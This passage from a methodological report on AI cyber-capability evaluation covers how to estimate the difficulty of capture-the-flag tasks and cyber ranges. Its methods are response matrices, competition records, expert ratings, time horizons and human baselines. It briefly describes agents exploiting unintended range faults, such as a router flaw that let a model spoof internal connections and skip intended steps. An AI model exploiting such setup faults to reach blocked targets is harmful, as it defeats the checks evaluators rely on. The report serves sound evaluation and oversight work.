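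Eight agents are too few to measure an individual task's difficulty. If the scores were simply pass or fail, the difficulty estimate for a typical task, which has a 16% success rate, would have a standard error of about 1 logit and a 95% interval almost 4 logits wide. On about a quarter of such tasks, all eight agents would fail by chance, leaving no finite difficulty estimate.

The matrix gives a much more certain estimate of the average difficulty of all 40 tasks than of any single task's difficulty, because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. It also shows very large differences between tasks. Two tasks with the same difficulty label, 0, have solve rates of 3% and 69%, a gap of roughly 4 logits, so the label seems to be a poor guide to what these models found hard.

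Stanford AIMS Lab's *NYU CTF Bench* has 400 entries, which it scores as pass or fail for 15 leaderboard submissions. That gives each entry a standard error of 0.52 logits at best, and only if the agents' results are independent once we know their ability and the task's difficulty. Submissions that share a language model or scaffold tend to fail at the same tasks for the same reasons. If the results of N agents on a task have a correlation of ρ, the agents are worth only

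N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 15 submissions would tell us about as much as four independent agents.

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani et al., 2026) rated NYU CTF Bench problems by how many of 12 earlier agent configurations had solved each one. It classed a problem as hard if no more than three had solved it, and very easy if at least nine had. A problem with three solves has an observed success rate of 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%, so some "hard" problems may be easy. The bands were good enough for choosing 50 varied problems for a cheap benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, solved all the very easy problems and a little over 40% of the hard ones. But it ran in a scaffold that some of the 12 configurations had also used, so this is weak evidence that the bands would hold for a very different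 agent.

A difficulty estimate fitted to old results applies only to the version of the target that the old agents attacked. If an earlier agent failed one of the broken NYU problems because files were missing, the problem is rated very hard, and the next agent to solve the repaired version looks exceptionally strong.

### Competition records

Most CTF tasks come from competitions, whose organisers record each challenge's points, the number of teams that solved it and the time until the first solve. Points are often just the authors' opinion of how hard a challenge is. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, the competition's authors chose the points in NYU CTF Bench, which range from 1 to 500. Other competitions automatically lower a challenge's points as more teams solve it, so the points give no information beyond the number of solves.

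The number of solving teams converts naturally into a difficulty. If the teams are about equally able, the challenge lies above their ability by the log-odds of failure, ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of teams that solved it. The trouble is deciding which teams to count. DownUnderCTF, an Australian competition, had 2,073 registered teams in 2023, of which 1,424 solved at least one challenge. Suppose that 142 teams solved a particular challenge:

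| Teams counted as having tried | Share that solved it | Difficulty minus the teams' ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2,073 (all registered teams) | 7% | 2.6 |
| 1,424 (teams with at least one solve) | 10% | 2.2 |
| 300 (a guess at how many really tried) | 47% | 0.1 |

A scoreboard shows which teams solved a challenge but usually not which ones tried and gave up. The teams that tried are probably better than average at that kind of problem, so even with a correct count of attempts, the solve rate would make the challenge look easier than it is for a typical team.

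Cybench rates its tasks by first-solve time, the time the fastest team needed, which depends on how many teams entered. Suppose teams' solving times have a median of 10 hours and their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The fastest of 100 teams would typically finish in about 50 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 in under 25. The same challenge would look twice as easy in the larger competition, though a typical team would still need 10 hours.

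Teams also decide when to start each challenge. Irregular notes that this choice may depend on the points on offer, the team's specialists or its time zone, and that the recorded time may include waiting for a slow computation. Team members may work on one challenge together or split up to attempt several at once, so the recorded time does not measure any one person's effort. Timing individual experts avoids some of these problems but costs much more.

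Results from recent competitions no longer reliably measure how hard challenges are for humans. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that teams at DiceCTF 2026 were first to solve several medium-difficulty challenges and openly credited their AI agents. At Insomni'hack, another competition, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the other three, one came as a file of about eight gigabytes that the organisers had to hand out physically, one was a game on a physical console, and one required talking the organisers into something in person.

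AI use may have distorted the difficulty ratings of recent challenges. Records from before AI tools spread are more reliable in this respect, but they cover old challenges whose solutions have been online for years, so agents may have memorised them.

Competition ratings also describe the challenge as the organisers hosted it, so they no longer apply if an evaluator turns on modern protections or adds a hint.

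### Expert ratings

Irregular developed SOLVE to rate challenges without holding a competition. An expert who knows the solution answers structured questions, and a formula turns the answers into four component scores from 0 to 10:

- **Code analysis:** how readable and complex the code is, how much of it there is, and how much of it an attacker can reach.
- **Vulnerability discovery:** how subtle the flaws are, how many types are involved, and how widely they are spread through the code.
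- **Exploit development:** how complicated the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver.
- **Expert knowledge:** how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires, for example in cryptography.

The overall score is close to the score of the hardest component. A newcomer should be able to solve challenges that score below 4, while those that score 9 or more usually require top research skills.

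Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023. The scores explained 83% of the variation in the number of solving teams and 72% in first-solve time, both on a logarithmic scale. Those two measures explained 88% of each other's variation, so SOLVE did nearly as well as could be expected. But with only 16 challenges, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% figure is about 57% to 94%. Irregular had also picked challenges across a wide range of difficulty, which makes a high figure more likely. The solvers were human teams, and Irregular warns that difficulty for people and difficulty for models may diverge.

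A SOLVE score is not in logits. To convert it, an analyst needs tasks that have both a score and a fitted difficulty, and can then fit a line through them:

δ = α + β × score

If difficulties in a suite have a standard deviation of 2 logits, and the scores explain 83% of their variation, a difficulty estimated from this line has a standard error of about 0.8 logits. Measuring the task that precisely with an agent of known ability would take about six well-matched runs, so an expert rating is quite valuable on a range where each run costs hundreds of dollars.

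SOLVE requires the rater to know the solution. Irregular excludes simulated network attacks and challenges where the solver has to find a flaw that the rater doesn't know about. Both exclusions would apply to Zero Energy, because it is a network with no planted route.

### Rating a whole attack

In 2026, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extended the method to multi-step attacks. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development, and adds reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering, and planning and orchestration. It divides these six capabilities into 21 finer ones, each with a table defining its scores. For the breadth of reconnaissance, 0 means the agent receives the target's address, and 10 means the target is hardened and actively hides itself.

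The evaluation's authors split the attack into steps and score five of the capabilities for each step. The sixth, orchestration, gets one score for the whole attack. Two formulas combine them:

step score = ln(Σeᶜ − (n − 1))

scenario score = orchestration / 5 + ln(Σeˢ − (n − 1))

Here c is a capability score within a step, s is a step score, and n is the number of scores in the sum. Two capabilities that both score 3.0 give a step score of 3.7, while scores of 3.0 and 1.9 give 3.2.

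Irregular's worked example is a ten-step attack that MITRE, a US research organisation, modelled on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, moving from the first machine to a second with stolen passwords, scores 3.4. Collecting and extracting data scores 3.0, and a later round of collection scores only 0.8. The ten steps combine to about 4.6. Orchestration scores 4.2, which adds 0.8 to the combined score and brings the total to 5.4. That total puts the attack in the "medium" band, although every step is in the "easy" band.

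The 1PL model partly supports this way of combining steps, if one point is worth one logit. When a strong agent has to pass every step, its odds of failing are about Σe^(δ − θ), the same as for a single task of difficulty ln(Σe^δ). The earlier range, with stage difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, would therefore behave like one task of difficulty 3.1. An agent with an ability of 5 completes that range 86% of the time, almost exactly as the single task predicts. The match is worse for an agent with an ability of 2, which completes the range 19% of the time against a predicted 24%.

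Nobody has shown that one SOLVE+ point corresponds to one logit of difficulty. Irregular reports no comparison of SOLVE+ scores with human or agent solve rates. Its own staff review the scores, which makes them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

The scores are also set before any agent runs. If a setup error let agents skip the hardest step of the APT29 attack, recalculating would lower the total from 5.4 to about 5.0, but someone would have to know about the error first.

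### Skill tiers

AISI rates its CTF-style tasks by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the numbers for a set of 70 tasks, which AISI keeps constant so that it can compare new models with old ones:

| Tier | Typical solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
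| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The tiers rank tasks by difficulty but do not show how much harder one tier is than another. The step from practitioner to expert might be 1 logit or 4, and measuring it requires solvers' results. A hierarchical model can use the tiers as groups, so that the difficulty estimate for a new practitioner task starts at the tier's average and changes as results come in.

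With eight expert tasks, a single faulty task can shift an agent's expert score by 12.5 percentage points. Comparisons between agents on the same tasks are safer because they don't depend on the tasks' difficulty labels. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 in all four tiers, and that would be true even if half of the tasks were in the wrong tier.

A difficulty tier describes the skill that the intended solution requires. If someone leaves the flag in a readable file, a beginner can solve the task even though it is still labeled expert.

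### Predicting difficulty from the description

A cheaper approach is to have software estimate difficulty from the task's text. Krsteski and Meyer tried this on their 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task's description, environment and permitted actions, and wrote out its reasoning. Five smaller models then measured how predictable each successive piece of that text was. A regression combined these measurements with features such as the structure of the description to predict how hard each task was relative to others in its benchmark.

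The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.399 for new tasks from benchmarks the regression was trained on, and 0.225 for tasks from a benchmark it was not trained on. Predicting difficulty from the length of the description alone gave a correlation of about 0.1.

These predictions are much weaker than SOLVE's, although the two tests are not directly comparable. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations and again assume a spread of 2 logits, the standard error is about 1.8 logits for a familiar benchmark and 1.95 for an unfamiliar one. Guessing the average without using the description would give an error of 2 logits. A new cyber range would probably be unfamiliar, since Cybench was the only cybersecurity benchmark among the 17.

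The main advantage of predicting difficulty is that it uses fewer tokens than running agents. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for running agents ten times on each. The predictions may be good enough for deciding which of several hundred candidate tasks to try first, but not for judging an agent.

Krsteski and Meyer also warn that the fitted difficulty they are trying to predict may reflect more than the intended challenge. A task looks hard if it is impossible or if the grader is too strict, and it looks easy if the agents have seen it before. A perfect prediction of fitted difficulty would reproduce these distortions.

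### Using the gap as an alarm

A difficulty prediction based on design documents can't account for deployment errors, which the documents don't show. On Zero Energy, the router fault let the model fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without first taking over the outside machines, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Zorz. A rater working from the network plan would have counted those machines as an obstacle.

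Raters should know where a range deliberately differs from a normal network. For example, AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines. Raters who assumed it was on could rate the difficulty too high.

Because the prediction ignores deployment errors, its gap from the observed difficulty can help expose them:

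observed δ − predicted δ = effect of the fault + errors in both estimates

Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with two coding tasks that OpenAI had audited. OpenAI found that the first task's instructions left out necessary information. Agents solved it only 9% of the time, and it was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The second task, where OpenAI found signs that models knew the solution, was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Both gaps are in the expected direction, but two examples can't show how often such gaps would be false alarms. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, about 6% of sound tasks would have a gap as large as the first, and 27% would have one as large as the second. In a suite of 300 tasks, using the second gap as the threshold would flag about 80 by chance.

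The precision of the prediction therefore determines which faults the alarm can detect. Suppose a fault makes a range 3 logits easier, and ten runs by an agent of known ability measure the deployed difficulty with a standard error of 0.7. If the predicted difficulty comes from an expert rating with a standard error of 0.8, the gap between predicted and measured difficulty is 2.8 times its standard error, which is a strong warning. If it comes from a text prediction with a standard error of 1.95, the gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, and most teams would ignore it.

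The alarm can work even if the agent succeeds in every run. If an agent of ability 2 succeeds in all 12 runs, its ability is at least 1.3 logits above the range's difficulty, so that difficulty is at most 0.7. If experts had rated the range at 4, their rating would be at least 3.3 logits above the difficulty inferred from the runs.

### Calibrating a new range

None of these sources gives a precise difficulty for a new range, so the team that builds the range has to measure its difficulty. To do this, the team needs agents that solve the range some of the time, and older tasks it can use to place those agents on a common scale.

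So far, each agent has solved Zero Energy either in every run or in none. One way to get a success rate in between is to limit a strong agent's token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of that size would have stopped about half of its runs. AISI could estimate the effect of different limits without new runs by using its existing logs to count how many runs had succeeded before reaching each limit.

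The limited agent counts as a different agent, with a lower ability that the team has to measure separately. Short tasks can't measure it, because AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its CTF-style tasks, so a limit of 73 million would never take effect. The link therefore has to be another long range. The Last Ones may now be too easy for the Astra models, but AISI has built a series of harder ranges since April, and any that the limited agent sometimes solves would work.

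For agents with their normal budgets, the links can include a set of shorter tasks. The team should choose tasks that the agents solve about 20% to 80% of the time, that test skills similar to those the new range tests, that have no public solutions, and that have not changed since earlier agents attacked them. Cybench is no longer suitable because leading models' success rate on it rose from single digits to practically 100% in about two years, according to Irregular.

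The number of runs depends on three sources of error. Chance affects the runs on the new range, the agents' abilities are themselves estimates, and each agent may be unusually good or bad at this particular range. For k agents with n runs each, the standard error of the range's difficulty is roughly

√((1/(n × I) + s² + τ²) / k)

I is the average information per run, s is the standard error of each agent's ability, and τ is the typical amount by which an agent's skill on one range differs from its general ability. Suppose that the agents' success rates on the range are spread evenly in logits from 12% to 88%, which makes I about 0.17. Sixty link tasks with an average information of 0.2 each make s about 0.29. The value of τ is a guess, here 0.7 logits:

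| Agents | Runs per agent | Total runs | Standard error of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.34 |

With a single agent, the standard error could never fall below 0.76, because more runs would not average out that agent's peculiarities. Five agents with ten runs each are a sensible minimum, and give a 95% interval of about ±1 logit. If the team can do more runs, it should add agents, preferably from different developers, before adding runs per agent.

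At the Astra models' median costs of $168 and $429 per solve, 50 runs would cost about $8,400 to $21,500. Failed runs may cost more, since they continue until the budget runs out, and weaker models may cost less. Even so, this is modest compared with the five months it took to build the range.

Calibration measures the difficulty of the range as deployed, so the team also needs a difficulty rating of the range as planned for comparison. Experts should record this rating before the first run, even if it is only a rough one based on the network plan.

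## Tying the scale to human performance

Calibration can show that a new range is 2 logits harder than an old one, but not whether either would be hard for a professional hacker. A scale fitted only to agents places them relative to each other and to the tasks, and analysts choose its zero point, so an ability of 2 could belong to an agent that beats most security experts or to one that loses to a student. Evaluators can tie the scale to human performance by defining each task's difficulty as the time human experts need to complete it. They can also have people attempt the tasks and add their results to the response matrix.

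### The time-horizon formula

METR's time horizons use the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve that METR fits for each agent:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task and p is the agent's chance of success. The slope β is the amount by which the agent's log-odds fall each time the task length doubles, and α is its log-odds on a task that takes one unit of time. The 50% time horizon h is the task length at which the log-odds reach zero:

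h = 2^(α/β)

Suppose an agent solves 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its log-odds are 1.2 and −0.6, a fall of 1.8 over three doublings, so β is 0.6. The log-odds reach zero two doublings after one hour, so the agent's time horizon is four hours.

The curve can also be written as p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), which is the 2PL formula with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But here β varies by agent rather than by task, and the difficulty is based on human performance, so the agents' results cannot change it.

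Some evaluators report an 80% horizon, where the log-odds of success are 1.39. For the agent in the example, this horizon is only 48 minutes. Two reports on the same agent could therefore differ by a factor of five just because they use different success thresholds.

METR typically had about four human attempts at each of its 228 software tasks, and it took the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts. Leaving out failures can make a hard task look shorter than it is, because the people who finish tend to be the faster ones. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

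### Does difficulty follow human time?

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating task difficulty from language models' results, without using human times, and then comparing the estimates with the human times for 170 METR tasks. The estimates came from a 2PL model fitted to results on several benchmarks, which covered 51% of the model-task pairs.

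Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the linear fit explained 81% of the variation. Human time increased by a factor of about 2.26 with each extra unit of difficulty. The response matrix included no human solvers, so the study linked two separate measurements of the same tasks.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. If ability rises steadily with release date while time horizons grow exponentially, then ability must be proportional to the logarithm of the horizon. That argument concerns trends across models and doesn't show that any particular task lies on the line, so the evidence for the line comes mainly from the regression.

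Once the line is known, it can convert a new task's fitted difficulty into a predicted human time. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the first-solve time, but they explained only 45% of the variation. The researchers also excluded every task that no model solved, because difficulty estimates for such tasks are unreliable. The check therefore provides little evidence about the hardest tasks, which matter most for a frontier agent.

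Krsteski and Meyer found a weaker link when they repeated the calibration on 1,676 tasks. The rank correlation between predicted and recorded human times was only 0.42, while an R² of 0.81 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.9. Part of the difference may arise because METR's tasks range from single-step actions to jobs lasting many hours, and a strong correlation is easier to get over such a wide range.

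Nguyen and Fithian estimated the curve's shape from the data instead of assuming a straight line. In METR's results for 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

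They also estimated each system's ability on an ordinary latent scale and stretched that scale to match METR's horizons, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's published horizons may therefore be closer to ability scores expressed in hours than to true measurements of task length. They would still rank agents well, but a horizon of "four hours" may not literally mean four hours.

### Horizons for hacking

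The link between time and difficulty in software engineering may not hold for hacking, so several groups have measured cyber horizons directly. An early study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), covered 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Only the 40 Cybench tasks had recorded human times, which were first-solve times. Peters, a software engineer, estimated most of the others with help from an AI model. The best agents had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months.

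METR's horizon for software tasks was about an hour at the time. Peters suggested that part of the tenfold gap arose because the human times came from elite competition teams, who finish much faster than the professionals METR had timed. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time is therefore the more reliable of Peters's two results. Peters later noted that all the data on longer tasks came from CTF competitions, and planned to pay a security expert for better time estimates.

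Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used ten professional security experts and 291 tasks to estimate time horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. According to Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, the firm had advertised for professionals to work on tasks "matched to your skills". Its horizons are therefore probably based on the times of suitable specialists, who would be faster than generalists. Ten people also cannot provide many timings for each of 291 tasks.

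GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* explains that the higher figure came from rerunning only the tasks the agent had failed. Some of the gain could be luck, because the agent got a second chance at its failures and kept all its successes.

A second chance can have a large effect. If attempts are independent, an agent with a 29% chance of success on each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in two. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, this alone would raise a horizon of 3.1 hours to 8.6 hours. But real attempts are not independent. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Luck would therefore add less than the calculation suggests, but a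 fair test of the larger budget would still rerun the successes as well as the failures.

The UK's AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its suite and uses expert estimates for the rest. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, which implies growth of a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth a year.

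| Study | Source of the human times | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | First-solve times for 40 tasks, mostly AI-assisted estimates for the other 512 | 6 minutes at 50% success | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, as reported by The Decoder | Ten professionals | About 3 hours at 50% success | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| AISI | Timings for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest | 16 minutes at 80% success (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

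The horizons in the table cannot be compared directly, because the studies used different models, budgets and success thresholds. With a slope of 0.6, for example, AISI's 16-minute horizon would become about 80 minutes at 50% success. The doubling times agree more closely, and AISI's estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time too. If experts overestimate the long tasks more than the short ones, newer agents get too much credit, because they are the ones that solve the long tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few human timings for them.

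Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above AISI's trend, but the suite could not measure by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, so the suite would probably be too easy to give a useful horizon for the Astra models, which came later.

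### The hours assigned to The Last Ones

Human times for whole ranges are even less certain. In April, Bowley (2026) reported in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that AISI expected a human expert to need 14 hours for The Last Ones. AISI's own account of the Mythos Preview tests gives 20 hours, and UK AISI and CAISI repeated "roughly 20 hours" in July.

AISI describes its figure as an estimate. The July assessment reports no timed human run and gives no basis for the number. AISI may have assumed a slower expert, counted the work differently or considered a changed version of the range, so readers can't tell whether the extra six hours reflect new evidence.

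The disagreement has only a small effect on the difficulty estimate. Twenty hours is 1.4 times 14, which is about 0.4 units of difficulty on the BRIDGE line, whereas a fault that made a target three units easier would correspond to cutting the human time by a factor of about 11. The more serious weakness is that both figures could be wrong in the same direction, and the only way to find out is to have people attack the range.

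The time human attackers need is also easy to confuse with the time spent building the test. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour run with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building it. Comparing the model with human attackers would require people to attempt the same network from the same starting position.

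### Human solvers in the response matrix

Giving each person a row in the matrix lets the analyst compare people with agents without converting anything into hours. The analyst can then set the average ability of a chosen group of people to zero. If the 1PL model holds, the odds of success on any task for an agent with an ability of 1.5 would be about 4.5 times those of a group member with average ability.

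The PACEbench figures mentioned earlier show how such a scale could work. Between 30% and 86% of human practitioners solved each of 17 tasks. If the practitioners were about equally able, the hardest task was 0.85 logits above their ability and the easiest was 1.8 logits below it. If their abilities differed widely, these distances would be somewhat too small. Assuming about equal ability, an agent that solved the hardest task half the time would be 0.85 logits better than the practitioners.

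This method counts failures, so it can use results from difficult attacks that nobody completes and that therefore have no completion times. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted cyber challenges. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to AI chatbots. Nearly all the participants failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI.

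RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The people running the agents used simple prompts that drew on no real cyber knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

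The agents were clearly better at these tasks than the participants, but results this lopsided can only put a lower bound on the gap in ability. If 50 people each failed a task once and an agent solved it in all ten runs, the agent's ability would be at least 3.4 logits above theirs, with 95% confidence.

The result also depends on which people took part. An agent that beats novices and general technical staff may still perform worse than a professional penetration tester, who is hired to break into clients' systems. Participants who had a chatbot should be a separate group in the fit, because their results measure a person and a model working together. In RAND's easiest attack chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, although RAND found that the gains across the study were generally not statistically significant.

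### Which human baselines catch a fault

A human time estimated from a target's design does not account for errors made in setting the target up. Suppose experts study the design and judge that an expert would need eight hours to break in. A technician then leaves an internal service exposed, and an expert who notices it needs only 30 minutes. The horizon calculation still counts the task as eight hours, whether or not the agent uses the exposed service.

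The horizon formula shows how large the resulting error is. If t is the time on the label and t′ is the time the deployed target really requires, an analyst who relies on this target alone gets

ĥ = h × t / t′

An agent with a true horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 would solve the designed target 14% of the time, but it solves the deployed one 65% of the time. Treating the task as eight hours long, the analyst would infer a horizon of 16 hours from that 65% success rate. This is the same error as the inflated ability in the three-logit example, expressed as a multiple instead of a sum. Results on sound tasks would reduce it, as they did there.

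Having people attempt the deployed target can prevent this, but only if they find the exposed service. The table shows what happens if four testers work on it and the evaluators use the geometric mean of their times:

| What the testers do | Their times | Human time used | Agent's estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four follow the planned route | 8 hours each | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| One finds the exposed service | 8, 8 and 8 hours, and 30 minutes | 4 hours | 8 hours |
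| All four find it | 30 minutes each | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

In the middle case, the most useful result is that one tester finished in a sixteenth of the time the others took, which is a strong reason to inspect the network. Evaluators who look only at the four-hour average would miss the cause, and their estimate of the agent's horizon would still be eight times too high. They should read the individual times and ask the fastest tester how they got in.

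More testers improve the odds of finding a fault. If each has a 25% chance of noticing the exposed service, the chance that at least one notices it is 68% with four testers and 90% with eight. Testers who receive the network plan, or who think their job is to confirm the intended attack, have little reason to look for other routes. Evaluators should ask them to take the quickest route the rules allow and to report anything that seems too easy, including shortcuts that would break the rules.

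Competition teams already have this incentive because they want to finish first. However, a first-solve record cannot reflect a shortcut that an evaluator introduces years later when setting up the same challenge for agents.

METR gave people and AI systems the same instructions, submission method and scorer, which is a good basis for catching faults. But its use of expert estimates could still hide a fault that makes a task impossible. If every human attempt fails and an expert's estimate of eight hours is used instead, the broken task looks like an ordinary long one, and each agent that fails it gets a lower time horizon. Peters found some entirely unsolvable tasks in existing cyber benchmarks. When no human succeeds, evaluators should check the target for faults before they accept an estimate.

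The RAND results show why testers must also be skilled enough to succeed at least some of the time. Nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, so those chains probably had no opening that almost anyone could use. But testers could have missed a subtle one, because people who cannot complete an attack by any route reveal little about which routes are open.

Even expert testers may miss what an agent finds. AISI notes that AI easily completes some tasks that humans find hard and struggles with others that humans do quickly. If only the agent discovers the exposed service, the human time stays at eight hours and the horizon is still 16 times too long. If only the people discover it, the human time falls to 30 minutes while the agent keeps failing 86% of its runs, and its estimated horizon becomes too short, dropping from one hour to about four minutes. A human baseline is therefore a useful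 check on the target but does not replace reading the agents' transcripts.

The target can also change after the human tests. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made on the same system. The later model was in effect attacking an easier target, and human times measured earlier could not have shown this. Evaluators therefore have to restore the target to its original state before every run, whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

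On a large range, testers can be useful without completing the whole attack. The fault on Zero Energy gave agents extra access at the start, so experts starting from the same position might have found it while looking for a way in. Timing each stage separately would also show where testers' times differ from the designers' estimates. If the designers expected the break-in to take ten hours and a tester reached an internal system in 20 minutes, the team would know which part of the network to inspect.

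## What an evaluation report should state

Outside readers benefit from build checks, transcript reviews and human baselines only if the evaluators publish them. Official guidance now covers some of this reporting, but mostly for tests in which a model answers questions rather than attacks networks.

### Two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026, NIST published a guide to the statistics of AI benchmarks, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates two things that a success rate can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of tasks in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar tasks the test could have included.

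Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often about the same, but they need different error bars. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model might do better or worse if it ran the same tasks again. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the evaluators may have happened to choose easy tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. With n tasks and r runs per task, the standard errors are

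benchmark accuracy: √(w / (n × r))

generalized accuracy: √((b + w/r) / n)

Here w is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, which is 0.09, and b is the variance of the success rates between tasks, which is 0.16. These are the resulting 95% margins:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | ±9 points | ±15 points |
| 40 | 10 | ±3 points | ±13 points |
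| 40 | 100 | ±1 point | ±12 points |
| 160 | 10 | ±1 point | ±6 points |

Extra runs soon make the first margin very small, but only extra tasks reduce the second by much. A cyber range is an extreme case, because twelve runs on Zero Energy still cover only one task.

Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of tasks, whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives margins of error that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

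CAISI, which helped produce AI 800-3, seems to use both kinds of error bar in one table of its GLM-5.2 assessment, though it labels both as the standard error. The model's score on CTF-Archive has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which is what the common formula gives for 285 tasks with one attempt each: √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) = 0.029. That error suits a claim about CTF tasks in general. The standard error on ExploitBench is only 0.9 points, which is probably too small for a claim about browser flaws in general, because the benchmark has only 41 of them. If the share of flags captured varied between flaws with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of flaws alone would add an error of 15/√41, or 2.3 points.

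### NIST's mixed model

To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model. Its simplest version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ, where δ follows a bell curve

This is the 1PL formula with the added assumption that difficulty across the wider set of tasks follows a bell curve. With that assumption, the model can predict the success rate on tasks that nobody has run.

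Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. The mixed model gave similar estimates to the plain averages, with narrower margins of error. But it needs more assumptions, including that the tasks resemble a random sample from the set the evaluators care about. That assumption is awkward for cyber testing because nobody has a list of all company networks to sample from.

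The fit also gives a difficulty estimate for each question, which can expose problems with the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

A mixed model can also split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. This split would be valuable in hacking evaluations. An agent that breaks into the same half of its targets every time and one that breaks into every target half the time both score 50%, but only the second threatens every network if the attacker can keep trying.

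### Guidance on running and reporting tests

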